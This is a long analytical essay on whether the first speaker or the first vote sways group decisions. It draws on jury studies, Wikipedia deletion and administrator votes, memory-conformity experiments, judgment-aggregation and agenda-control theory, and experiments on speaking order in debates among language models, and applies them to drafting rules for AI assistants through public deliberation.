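Juries are a good place to study whether early speakers sway real groups. Jurors talk face to face and usually have to agree, and researchers can compare the verdict with what the jurors thought beforehand. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, about two-thirds of which used mock juries. Only three of the studies it describes varied the order in which jurors voted, and all three were by the psychologist James Davis and his colleagues.

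### The first ballot

The side with a majority on a jury's first ballot usually wins. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and reconstructed how each jury had first split. The first-ballot majority's verdict became the final verdict more than 90% of the time. Later studies of real and mock juries put the figure at about 90%.

This doesn't show that early opinions win, because a ballot counts everyone's opinion, whoever spoke first. If nine of twelve jurors favor conviction before anyone speaks, they would probably get a conviction even if every juror had equal influence. If the speaking order is random and the majority always wins, the first speaker is on the winning side in 75% of nine-to-three juries, and so looks influential, because most jurors are on that side. Any claim that the first opinion usually prevails needs to be compared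 with a baseline like this.

Devine and colleagues pooled studies that recorded jurors' opinions before deliberation. Six-person juries, nearly all of them mock juries, ended as follows:

| Jurors favoring conviction at the start | Convicted | Acquitted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4 of 6 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3 of 6 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 2 of 6 | 3% | 79% | 17% |
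| 1 of 6 | 1% | 92% | 7% |

When a jury is almost evenly split, one more vote on either side makes a large difference. Mock juries also lean toward acquittal, and *A Jury of One* notes that minorities arguing for acquittal persuade other jurors more easily than minorities arguing for conviction. Real juries may lean less. Among juries that split evenly on the first ballot, 5 of 10 convicted in one field study and 71% of 24 convicted in another. A group writing AI rules has no presumption of innocence, so it probably wouldn't have a similar lean.

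Majorities may prevail largely because they make more arguments. In a 1984 experiment by Stasser and colleagues, two members of a four-person majority argued for the other side. Jurors changed their minds in line with the number of arguments for each verdict rather than the initial split. A majority can also prevail when the group has enough information to make a better choice. Stasser and Titus (1985) simulated a political caucus in which each member read a partial description that made the best candidate look worse. The members could have corrected this by pooling their information, but the groups chose the candidate that most members had preferred at the start.

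An order effect is still possible, because jurors often talk before they vote. Hastie and colleagues found that 28% of juries voted as soon as they entered the room, while 35% waited until after extensive discussion. AOM Insights' *The Best Way to Take Straw Polls before Group Decisions* cites a study in which two-thirds of juries held an unofficial vote within the first half hour. Jurors who spoke before the first ballot may have influenced it.

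There is also some evidence of momentum. Norbert Kerr found in 1981 that the direction of a jury's first shift predicted its verdict better than the first ballot did, and that juries rarely reversed direction. The first juror to switch may have influenced others to follow, or may have been the first to notice which verdict the evidence supported.

### Changing the order of a straw poll

In a 1988 experiment, Davis and colleagues controlled the voting order in mock juries with three members on each side. In some juries the members voted one at a time, with everyone on one side going first, and in others they all voted at once. The poll took place either before any discussion or after five minutes of it.

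In the sequential polls, half the jury agreed with the fourth voter, but the first three votes had all gone the other way. Fourth voters who favored acquittal were five times as likely to switch as comparable jurors who voted simultaneously, but only if the poll came before discussion. Fourth voters who favored conviction switched more often than comparable simultaneous voters both before discussion and after five minutes of it, especially after the discussion.

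The effect on verdicts was smaller. Juries acquitted 75% of the time when the side favoring acquittal voted first, 61% when the side favoring conviction voted first, and 69% when everyone voted simultaneously. One likely reason the effect was smaller is that jurors who switch in a straw poll can switch back in the discussion that follows. Switching may also have been rare even when it was five times as likely.

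The order of the poll made a difference of 14 percentage points, roughly half as much as one juror's starting opinion. In the pooled results above, a shift of one juror from an even split changed the acquittal rate by about 30 points, although those results mix many different cases.

The effect is also far smaller than the averaging models would suggest. In Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model of peers, the first three of six speakers together hold 8/9 of the weight in the final consensus. If mock jurors had behaved like those peers, the side that voted first would nearly always have won. This is only a loose test of the model, because a verdict isn't a number on a scale, but earlier speakers seem to sway jurors much less than they sway the model's peers.

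Even the 14-point gap is uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 61% and 75%, an experimenter would need about 170 juries in each order, which is more than 2,000 people in juries of six. Devine and colleagues note that many mock-jury studies don't analyze results by jury because their samples are too small. They conclude from Davis's work that the polling sequence may well change jurors' preferences, but that its influence on verdicts is not yet clear.

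Two later experiments by the same team found similar effects. In 1989, they used juries split four to two. When the two minority jurors voted first, the third voter, who belonged to the majority, was much more likely to switch sides than in a simultaneous poll. In 1993, they found that jurors in civil cases recommended different damages depending on whether the earlier figures had been rising or falling. This effect was strongest after five minutes of discussion, so a short discussion before a poll does not reliably prevent it. The damages result also involves anchoring, since each earlier juror named a number.

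Changing who talked to whom first had a larger effect in one experiment. Kameda and Sugimori (1995) gave six-person juries a capital case, with four members on one side and two on the other. Half of the juries discussed it as a full group from the start and usually chose the death penalty. The other half began in two groups of three, one of which always contained both members of the minority. These juries never chose the death penalty, and most reached no verdict.

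The two dissenters were together in a group of three, where they formed the majority. This supports the conjecture, drawn from Asch's experiments, that a dissenter who speaks early can keep another from giving in. However, the early conversations differed in both membership and sequence, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of speaking order. For an assembly on AI that begins in small groups, as many do, the result suggests that how people are assigned to tables could matter more than who speaks first at each table.

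### When the first answer is the final answer

A much larger figure comes from research on students. Anderson and Kilduff (2009), in *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, videotaped small groups solving problems. According to O'Reilly's *People Are Swayed by a Dominant Personality*, the groups had four members and worked on math questions from the GMAT, a business school admission test. For 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anybody proposed.

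Nobody assigned the speaking order, though, and mathematics problems have correct answers. A student who calls out an answer has usually worked something out first, and if the answer is right, the others have no reason to replace it. The 94% therefore reflects the advantages of both speaking first and being right. If the experimenters had arranged for someone to open with a wrong answer and counted how often the group kept it, the result would be much stronger evidence of the effect of speaking first.

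The effect could be stronger or weaker for AI rules. No calculation can show a group that its first proposal about the tobacco company is wrong, which might make the group less likely to abandon it. But people have their own opinions about being lectured by software, so they may have alternatives to offer, whereas a student stuck on a mathematics problem may have none.

### Votes on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's deletion debates provide far more data. An editor nominates an article for deletion, and others vote in public to keep or delete it and explain why. An administrator closes the debate, normally after at least a week, and rarely goes against the majority.

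Mayfield and Black (2019) collected 402,440 debates over whether to delete Wikipedia articles and analyzed 369,592 of them in *Analyzing Wikipedia Deletion Debates with a Group Decision-Making Forecast Model*. Articles survived 62.2% of the time when the first vote was to keep them, compared with 20.7% across all debates. They were deleted 84.5% of the time when the first vote was to delete, compared with 63.9% overall.

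Mayfield and Black say they can't call this an effect of the first vote. A vote to keep may persuade later voters, or a good article may attract such a vote early. Their analysis did not include the articles themselves, so it can't separate these explanations.

The comparison also exaggerates the importance of being first, because a debate with any vote to keep is already more likely than average to end with the article kept. By Mayfield and Black's count, 64.0% of all votes to keep succeeded, wherever they came in the debate, as did 82.0% of votes to delete. Compared with those rates, an opening vote has almost no advantage. This comparison is imperfect too, because long debates contribute more votes to the count and late votes succeeded less often. Still, the gap between 62% and 21% shouldn't be read as the effect of speaking first, partly because the first voter follows the nominator,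 who opens each debate with the case for deletion.

Researchers disagree about whether voters in Wikipedia's deletion debates follow one another. An earlier study by Taraborelli and Ciampaglia found that later votes tended to mirror early ones, and called this herding. Wang (2023), in *Social and Language Influence in Wikipedia Articles for Deletion Debates*, checked whether voters become more likely to side with the majority as votes accumulate. Her preliminary results pointed to some "anti-herding" instead, especially in longer debates. Editors who disagree with the majority may be keener to speak up, or the result may be an artifact, because disagreement makes debates longer.

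The most useful comparison comes from another kind of Wikipedia vote. In *Governance in Social Media*, Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg (2010) studied 2,794 elections in which editors decided whether to make a colleague an administrator. The first few votes predicted the result well. The researchers also tested whether the order of those votes mattered when the number on each side stayed the same, such as whether a candidate with four early supporters and one early opponent did worse if the opponent voted first. With a few exceptions, they found no strong evidence that order made a difference.

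This comparison comes close to a direct test for an order effect. It suggests that early votes predict the outcome mainly because they reveal how strong the candidate is. But it rearranged only the early votes, so it can't show what would have happened if an opponent had voted first instead of fiftieth. Voters could also read the whole record before deciding, which isn't possible in a live discussion. Editors chose when to vote, so here too the order was observed rather than randomly assigned. Muchnik and colleagues did assign early up-votes at random, and found that those votes raised final ratings.

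Leskovec and colleagues also looked at editors who had voted in hundreds of elections. At the same level of earlier support, some editors were much more likely than others to vote in favor. The average response to earlier votes may therefore describe hardly anyone, and an assembly of a few dozen people could be much more or much less prone to copying than the average suggests.

### Whose memory people believe

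Members of an assembly also have to remember things, such as what an expert said in the plenary session. In *Speaking order predicts memory conformity after accounting for exposure to misinformation*, Hewitt, Kane and Garry (2013) reanalyzed five experiments with a total of 400 people. Pairs watched a film through polarizing glasses, unaware that each person was seeing a slightly different version. In some of the experiments, one person saw the main character steal a wallet and the other saw him put it back. The pairs discussed the film and then took a memory test separately.

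When a partner mentioned a detail that contradicted what a person had seen, that person later adopted the partner's version 57% of the time if they had spoken second about the detail and 31% of the time if they had spoken first. Second speakers also heard such details more often.

The participants decided for themselves who spoke first, so people who resist suggestion may simply be quicker to speak. Hewitt and colleagues ruled out some versions of this explanation. People who tended to speak first were no better at remembering the details that the pairs hadn't discussed, and in four of the five experiments they were no more confident. The researchers could not rule out a difference in personality, such as extraversion.

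The effect seems to come from agreeing aloud. Second speakers were more likely to accept their partner's version during the discussion, and once the researchers accounted for that agreement, speaking order was no longer a statistically significant predictor of later mistakes. People may have come to believe what they had gone along with, or they may have just repeated their earlier answer.

Wright and Carlucci did control the order. As Hewitt and colleagues recount, people who watched a conversation rated the first speaker as more accurate and more confident, even when it was clear that the speakers hadn't chosen who would begin. They were also more likely to repeat the first speaker's version as their own memory. The suggested explanation is that people assume whoever brings up a topic usually knows most about it, which is sensible in ordinary conversation but misleading when the order is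 arbitrary.

These experiments are among the better evidence that going first can give a speaker unjustified credibility. They tested memory rather than values, and the people affected were onlookers. But if assembly members respond the same way, a member who misremembers the briefing and happens to speak first could do more damage than one who makes the same mistake later. Drawing the first speaker by lot would not remove that advantage, because listeners in these experiments gave the first speaker credit even when they knew the speaker hadn't chosen to go first.

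### Who goes first when nobody decides

When people choose for themselves who speaks first, confidence seems to matter more than knowledge. In one experiment in Hewitt and colleagues' analysis, the experimenters falsely told some participants that they could see the film better than their partner. These participants remembered the film no more accurately, but they felt more confident and were more likely to speak first. Because the experimenters created the belief, the result is evidence that it caused the difference.

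Anderson and Kilduff found something similar about dominance, a personality trait that includes assertiveness. Dominant students gained influence because they behaved in ways that made them seem competent, and their groups rated them as more competent than they were. Such people would gain influence from any position in the speaking order, so when a group follows its first speaker, the cause may be that person's assertiveness rather than the order.

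According to Devine and colleagues, jurors choose a foreperson quickly and with little discussion of anyone's merits. The person they choose tends to be male, better educated and of higher status, and is often one of the first to speak. Forepersons then do 25% to 35% of the talking, compared with an equal share of about 8% in a jury of twelve. They can also influence who speaks next, and Devine and colleagues suggest they might start a poll with jurors who agree with them.

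Jurors who talk more don't always have more influence over the decision. No study in the review found that forepersons had disproportionate influence over whether a defendant was liable. Their influence on damages looks stronger. In one study, the correlation between the amount the foreperson wanted before deliberation and the jury's award was 0.44. But if a jury just averaged its members' independent opinions, each member's opinion would have a correlation of about 0.41 with the award in a jury of six, and about 0.29 in a jury of twelve. So a correlation of 0.44 would suggest little extra influence in a jury of six, but more in a jury of twelve.

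Rielmann's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *The Role of Group Composition in Shaping Perceived Influence in Citizen Assemblies*, summarizes research in which men tend to speak more than women in mixed groups, are interrupted less and receive more acknowledgement. One of the cited studies found that a woman's influence halves when she is the only woman in the group. These studies mostly measure how much people speak and how others treat them, rather than who speaks first.

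An unequal speaking order biases a decision only if the people who speak first hold different opinions from the rest. If confident people are no more permissive than anyone else about legal but harmful businesses, letting them start produces chance variation but no consistent bias. Suppose w, the pull of the first speaker, is 0.2 as before, and first speakers rate the tobacco case at 5.5 in groups that average 5. The result is then off by only 0.1 points. The gap between first speakers and their groups could be much wider on a question that divides people by education or gender. Nobody seems to have measured this gap for questions about AI behavior.

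### Deliberation with a facilitator

Early speakers should have less influence in citizen deliberations than in juries. Deliberative Polls, for example, which have much the same format as Meta's forums, end in a private survey instead of a joint verdict.

In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin and colleagues looked for domination in the small groups of 21 Deliberative Polls. By their definition, domination occurs when a group's average opinion moves toward the initial opinions of its socially advantaged members. They found that this did not happen routinely or strongly. This is the most reassuring evidence available about systematic bias, because it comes from real deliberations on public questions and measures opinions instead of speaking time.

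In research summarized by Rielmann, more privileged participants kept dominating discussions despite ground rules meant to prevent it. Dominating a discussion does not necessarily change other people's opinions. Participants may still feel that they had little say, which affects whether they accept the result.

Rielmann tried to make people feel more influential by changing the order of meetings. Thirty-six students discussed university budget cuts twice, once in a group of their own gender and once in a mixed group, in random order. Neither the type of group nor the order significantly affected how influential the students felt, and the women felt more influential than the men. Rielmann had calculated that the experiment needed 52 people, so the results are weak evidence either way.

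Luskin and colleagues' result doesn't settle whether speaking order has an effect. Their measure tracks social advantage, but the first speaker may be advantaged in one group and disadvantaged in the next. If first speakers each swayed their own group somewhat, the shifts could cancel out across hundreds of groups and not show up as domination, even if they changed the outcome in individual groups. Randomly assigning the first speaker could reveal such an effect. Meta's 2022 forum had 890 rooms, well over the roughly 340 groups needed to detect a gap like the one Davis and colleagues found in juries.

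## How a sequence of votes becomes a written rule

The fourth premise of the argument about order is that an early opinion's extra weight survives when votes are combined. Whether it does depends on the voting rule. Groups also usually settle one question at a time, and the order of the questions can decide the result even when no one influences anyone else.

### Three linked questions

Suppose three people are writing a rule about a sensitive topic. They vote on three statements:

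- **Risk:** the topic carries serious risk.
- **Link:** if the topic carries serious risk, the assistant must decline to discuss it.
- **Decline:** the assistant must decline to discuss it.

| | Risk | Link | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent. Voter 2 thinks the topic is risky but that people should get an answer anyway, while voter 3 would decline risky topics but doesn't think this is one. The majority's answers nevertheless contradict one another, a problem philosophers call the *discursive dilemma*. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) uses the same pattern of answers in an example about a budget deficit.

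If the group votes on Risk and Link first, both pass by two to one, and the group is committed to declining. If it votes on Decline first, the statement fails by two to one. If the group then accepts either Risk or Link, it must reject the other.

The majority gets its way on the first two questions and loses on the last. Whoever orders the questions therefore chooses which voter's opinions the finished rule fully matches: voter 1's if Decline comes last, voter 2's if Link comes last, and voter 3's if Risk comes last.

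The result would depend on the order of the questions even if the three voters lived in different countries and voted in secret. In the research on juries and cascades, order affected people's opinions, whereas here it affects how their votes combine into a result. Private voting can protect people from one another's influence, but it doesn't remove this second effect.

The problem needn't be rare. Logicians treat an if-then statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, which leaves four consistent sets of answers to these questions. If three voters each picked one of the four at random, the majority's answers would contradict each other in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. In very large groups, the figure would approach 25%. Real opinions aren't random, so these figures don't predict how often real groups would contradict themselves.

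### When the order of linked questions matters

In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004), the philosopher Christian List assumes that a group follows its own opinion on each new statement unless its earlier decisions already imply an answer, which then binds it. Under this assumption, two voting orders can lead to opposite decisions on some statement if and only if the statements the group would accept when considering each on its own can't all be true together.

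In a working-paper version, List (2002) gives an example with a worse result than the case above. Three members of a government all oppose a tax increase. Two of them want to spend more on education, two on health care, and two on defense. Everyone agrees that all three increases together would require higher taxes. If the government votes on spending first, it ends up with a tax increase that every member opposes. If it votes on taxes first, it has to drop whichever spending increase comes last.

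Even a carefully designed voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. List shows that, for questions linked in this way, no rule can at once treat all members equally, apply the same test to every statement, settle every question and give results that never depend on the order of the votes.

A group could prevent contradictions by requiring more than a simple majority. With three linked statements, each would need more than two-thirds support to be accepted. Fewer than a third of the members would then oppose any accepted statement, so at least one member must agree with all of them, and statements that one consistent person accepts can't contradict each other. But the three voters above would accept nothing, since no answer has more than two-thirds support. With ten linked statements, each would need more than 90% support.

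Majority decisions are also consistent, whatever order the votes are taken in, if the members can stand in a line so that, for every statement, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The decisions then match the opinions of the person in the middle. The three voters can't line up this way. Voter 1 would have to stand between the others to keep the supporters of Risk together and the supporters of Link together. But Voter 1 is the only supporter of Decline, so there would be an opponent of Decline on each side.

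Groups could also stop applying the same test to every statement. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) contrast groups that vote on the premises and accept whatever follows with groups that vote only on the conclusion. A developer that wants its specification to include the rationale for its rules has a reason to ask voters about the premises. In the example, though, the assistant would then refuse requests that two of the three voters want it to answer.

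Anthropic's Polis vote avoided this kind of path dependence by scoring each statement separately, so no decision bound a later one. But separate scoring can let conflicting statements all pass. Risk, Link and "the assistant may discuss the topic" each have two supporters out of three, and a constitution containing all of them would leave the conflict to be resolved during training.

Path dependence also gives people a reason to vote insincerely. Suppose the group will vote on Risk, then Link, then Decline, and voter 2 mainly wants the assistant to answer. Voter 2 believes Risk but can defeat it by voting against it. Link then passes, nothing commits the group to declining, and Decline fails. The company would read that the public considers the topic safe, when two of the three voters consider it dangerous. A secret ballot would make this easier, because nobody could notice that voter 2 had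 switched.

Even one person's opinion can depend on the order of questions. List imagines someone who is initially inclined to believe both that young people should be free to plan their own lives, which would rule out compulsory national service, and that such service reduces crime, which would justify it. Whichever belief the person considers first can determine their opinion of national service. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use the same model to explain why people's choices change with the way a problem is presented. The order of questions in a survey can therefore affect people's opinions even when they answer alone.

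### Votes between pairs of options

Groups often choose a rule by comparing options two at a time, and the order of the comparisons matters when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three members' preferences form such a cycle in the tobacco case. Two prefer the plain business plan to the plan with a warning, two prefer the plan with a warning to refusal, and two prefer refusal to the plain plan.

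If the winner of one vote faces the remaining option, the option that enters last always wins, which is the reverse of a first-speaker advantage. For example, the plain plan beats the warning and then loses to refusal.

Members who look ahead would vote differently. They would see that if the plain plan wins the first vote, the final result is refusal, but if the warning wins the first vote, it also wins the second. Since two of them prefer the warning to refusal, the warning wins. The other two orders also produce different winners from before, but each option still wins under one of the three orders.

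Cycles become much harder to avoid when options differ in several ways at once. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that a chain of majority votes can then generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. A clause about risky businesses could vary in how much the assistant helps, how strongly it warns, and whether it asks what the user intends.

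This gives great power to a person who controls which proposals come to a vote. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with four policies, which the proposer ranks w, x, y, z. The policy in force is z, and the three voters have these rankings:

- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

The proposer offers y, then x, then w, and each replaces the one before it by two votes to one. The group ends up with w, although all three voters prefer the original policy, z.

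Looking ahead doesn't protect the voters. If they reject y in the first of the three rounds, the proposer still has time to get x through, and a majority prefers w to x. Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, such a proposer always gets her favorite policy if every other policy has an alternative that she and a majority both prefer to it. In the standard model of voting, this condition almost always holds when policies vary in three or more ways.

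The result depends on a single proposer who can adapt each proposal to the last vote, and on a known end to the process. An assembly with a professional drafting team and a final weekend could come close to meeting these conditions. If the proposer had to fix the sequence in advance, voters who look ahead would limit her to x in this example, so publishing the agenda beforehand could reduce her power. Ali and colleagues also cite research in which the proposer has much less power when the group can reconsider indefinitely.

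Real voters may not be so easy to steer. Plott and Levine, two members of a large flying club, had a chance to shape the agenda of a meeting that would choose the club's aircraft by majority vote. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), their article, concludes that controlling the agenda alone can sometimes determine a group's decision, but that the limits of this power were still unknown.

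Reciprocity can also help proposals that come early. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had committees vote on a series of yes-or-no proposals known in advance. Members traded votes in ways that favored the early proposals, even when a chair had set the order. The chairs ordered proposals to suit themselves, and the other members did little to punish them. An assembly that votes on a specification clause by clause might behave similarly, though its members would have less reason to trade votes if they had no personal stake in particular clauses.

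### The advantage of writing the draft

Whoever writes the draft can have power even without a cycle. Suppose five people rate how readily an assistant should raise ethical concerns about the tobacco company, from 0 (never) to 10 (always). Their ratings are 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10, and each person prefers rules closer to their own rating. If anyone could propose an amendment, a rule at 4, the median, would beat every alternative in a head-to-head vote.

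Suppose a company wants as many warnings as possible and offers a single draft, which the five can only accept or reject. If they reject it, the existing rule stays in force. The median member, at 4, will accept any draft that is no further from 4 than the existing rule is, and the members at 7 and 10 will agree. The company can therefore get a draft as high as 5 approved if the existing rule is at 3, and as high as 8 if it is at 0.

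Romer and Rosenthal developed this model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) to explain votes on public spending. They found that a worse fallback gives the proposer more power, because voters will accept more to avoid it. Voters can even be better off if an official may impose some spending without a vote, because the official can then no longer threaten them with no spending. They suggested testing the model on school budgets in Oregon, where a district's fallback depended on what it had spent around 1916.

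This advantage is separate from anchoring, because it would exist even if reading the draft changed nobody's opinion. It would disappear if members could put their own proposals to a vote. No public process so far has asked people to accept or reject a company's whole draft in a binding vote, so the danger is still hypothetical for AI rules. OpenAI's staff had a different power, since they chose which proposals to adopt after the public had answered.

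### How much of an early opinion survives the count

The same five ratings can show how the first speaker's extra influence affects the result under each method of aggregation. Suppose the other members each move a fifth of the way toward the first speaker's rating, and nobody else has any influence. If the member at 10 speaks first, the ratings become 2.8, 4.4, 5.2, 7.6 and 10. If the member at 1 speaks first, they become 1, 2.6, 3.4, 5.8 and 8.2.

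People vote for a warning if their rating is above 5. The cross-group score is the share in favor among the three members who started lowest, multiplied by the share in favor among the two who started highest, much as Anthropic did with its two opinion groups. In the last row, the facilitator writes a summary that is a fifth of the way from the average to the opening speaker's rating.

| Method | No discussion | Member at 10 opens | Member at 1 opens |
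|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Median | 4.0 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Majority vote on a warning | Fails, 2 to 3 | Passes, 3 to 2 | Fails, 2 to 3 |
| Cross-group score | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Facilitator's summary | 5.0 | 6.8 | 3.6 |

The mean passes on the extra weight in full, and the median does no better here. The gap between the two orders is 1.8 points for both, because the median member moves when the whole group does. The median's resistance to extreme values, which is why people often recommend it, helps only when the early speaker sways a few people. If the member at 10 had persuaded only the member at 7, who moved to 9, the mean would have risen by 0.4 and the median would have stayed at 4.

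Under majority voting, anchoring either leaves the outcome unchanged or reverses it. The member at 4 has to cross 5 for the warning to pass, so a pull of less than a sixth would have changed nothing. Majority voting is therefore safe from anchoring unless the question is close, and an organizer can't tell from the final vote alone whether it was.

The cross-group score is the most resistant to a push in favor of a rule. Anthropic's cut-off was 0.723, and the opening speaker raised the score only to 0.33 by winning over one of three opponents. If software redrew the groups after the discussion and placed that opponent with the supporters, the score would fall back to 0. But the score is less resistant to a push to block a rule. If one group supports a clause unanimously and the other by 75%, an early opponent who lowers the second figure to 70% brings the score below the cut-off, and the clause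 fails despite its broad support.

A facilitator's summary can add to the first speaker's influence. In the table, the first speaker sways the members and then receives extra weight in the summary, which widens the gap between the two orders to 3.2 points. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in a deliberation about AI, but it is plausible because a facilitator listens much like the onlookers in the memory experiments, who gave more credit to whoever spoke first. The facilitator could skew the result even if all five members kept their original opinions and recorded them in private. Publishing those private ratings beside the summary would let the members see the skew.

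## Order effects when language models deliberate

Language models can now summarize discussions in place of a facilitator. They also draft group statements, as the Habermas Machine does, and some researchers use them as stand-ins for human participants. An order effect in a model could therefore influence a consultation directly, whether or not people show the same effect.

Order effects are also easier to measure in models than in people, because experimenters can restart a group of models with the same members, question and instructions, and change only the speaking order.

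### A stronger model among weaker ones

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran debates between one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models took turns answering multiple-choice questions and giving reasons over four rounds, and each could read every earlier answer. The majority answer in the last round became the group's answer. The researchers tested ten pairings of models on 798 questions from four test sets, and the stronger model spoke either first or last in every round.

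The researchers measured influence by comparing the group's answer with the answers the models had given alone, counting questions on which the two sides had disagreed and the group settled on one side's answer. The stronger model won 79.8% of these disagreements when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Speaking first therefore roughly doubled the weaker side's share, from about 20% to 41%, although the stronger model still won most of the disagreements.

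The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Groups got 68.8% of the questions right when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. The disagreements that counted made up about 45% of the questions, so a 21-point shift changed the winner on roughly 9% of all questions. On some of those, both sides were wrong or the weaker side was right. In either order, the groups did better than the stronger model alone, which scored 62.3%.

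The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of speaking first. A stronger model that speaks last has to contradict two copies of the same weaker model, which are likely to agree with each other, so it faces a majority as well as a late turn. Running the debates with the stronger model in the middle would help separate the two effects.

The order effect was larger when the models were closer in ability. The researchers estimate that it would be about 26 points for models whose solo accuracy differs by 8 points, and about 15 points for models that differ by 36. This is worrying for questions of value, where no member of a group is obviously the strongest.

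Xu and colleagues also tried to offset the disadvantage of speaking last. When they instructed the stronger model to be less agreeable, the share of disagreements it won rose from 58.8% to 68.4%, and the group's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 68.1%. When they also instructed the weaker models to be more agreeable, the stronger model won even more often, but accuracy fell to 67.2%. The groups apparently lost some of the weaker models' useful contributions when those models deferred too readily.

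### Simultaneous and sequential moral judgements

Unlike those questions, disputes about AI rules often have no correct answer. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault, selecting those that had most divided the human commenters. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated the dilemmas in pairs, choosing among five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was.

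In the simultaneous format, each model gave a verdict before reading the other's. If they disagreed, they read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. In the sequential format, the second model read the first one's verdict before giving its own.

In the simultaneous format, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini revised theirs in 28% to 41% of debates. But in the sequential format, GPT-4.1 became the most compliant of the three. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed within one round nearly 90% of the time.

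When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude second, they agreed within one round only 40% of the time, compared with 66% when neither had read the other's verdict. If anything, reading GPT-4.1's verdict seems to have moved Claude away from it, which cannot happen in the averaging models of deliberation.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate *inertia*, the tendency to repeat one's own last verdict, from conformity to the other models. The model gives each verdict a score, and a higher score makes the verdict more likely:

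score = baseline + α × (1 if the model chose this verdict last round, otherwise 0) + γ₁ × (times others chose it in earlier rounds) + γ₂ × (times others have chosen it so far this round)

The baseline reflects the particular dilemma and the language model's general leanings. The table lists α, γ₁ and γ₂ as the factors by which they multiply the odds of a verdict.

| Model | Its own verdict last round | Each matching verdict in earlier rounds | Each matching verdict earlier in the same round |
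|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 has not yet answered and is equally likely to choose either of two verdicts. If one earlier speaker has chosen the first verdict, the odds that GPT-4.1 also chooses it rise to 9.2 to 1, or about 90%. For Claude, the probability would be about 51%.

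These numbers also explain how GPT-4.1 could keep to its own verdict in one format and adopt the other model's in another. In the simultaneous format, it had already given a verdict before it read the other model's, and it gave its own much more weight. When it spoke second, it had not yet given one. Deutsch and Gerard found something similar in people, who conformed much less after writing down their own judgement.

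The order could also change the final verdict. When all three models debated in sequence, they reached agreement on almost every dilemma. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude third, they cleared the writer of blame in over 70% of cases. GPT-4.1 also favored that verdict when it answered alone. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. One likely reason is that Gemini tended to follow GPT-4.1, so Claude faced two models that disagreed with it when it spoke third, but could influence Gemini when it spoke second.

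Newer models have replaced all three, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that their results may not apply to later models that reason before answering. The results didn't apply to every model of the time either. In further debates, DeepSeek-V3.2 stuck to its verdicts as firmly as GPT-4.1, but its odds of choosing a verdict halved if another model had already given that verdict in the same round. A developer would therefore have to test the model it planned to use.

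### Why some debates favor the first speaker and others the last

An early advantage in a debate doesn't always last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) assigned three copies of a small model the roles of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American. They ran the debates in all six speaking orders, with opening statements, ten rounds of argument and closing remarks. Another model scored each contribution from 1 to 7 for agreement with a political statement.

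Speaking order significantly affected the average scores in debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and first rounds, all three speakers leaned further right if the Republican spoke first and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral speaker had spoken first.

Long discussions may therefore weaken a first-speaker advantage, but the study's design could also explain why it faded. Each model had instructions to keep a political identity, which would pull it back toward its assigned opinion. The Republican models also tended to drift toward the Democratic ones regardless of speaking order, so the underlying model's own leanings may have outweighed the effect of order. Citizens have no such instructions, and the two groups in the tobacco example might well stay where their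 first speakers had led them.

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, found a more durable advantage for the first speaker in one-on-one debates. They told each model to convince its opponent and let the two argue until they agreed. The model that began won 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the model and which side it argued. They suggest that training on human approval makes models too ready to agree with whatever they have just read. This would favor the first speaker, because the other model has to respond to an opinion before stating its own.

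A different experiment found that the last opinions had the most influence. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had each model answer a question independently. The models then read all the answers in a list and could revise their own. Only the order of the list varied. Putting correct answers last raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on logic puzzles from 87.2% to 90.4%, and a much smaller model's from 41.2% to 64.0%.

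Wrong answers also had more influence when they came last. In an extreme test on a few questions, the researchers started with 40 answers on one side, then added answers from the other side. Twenty late answers were enough to change the outcome about half the time.

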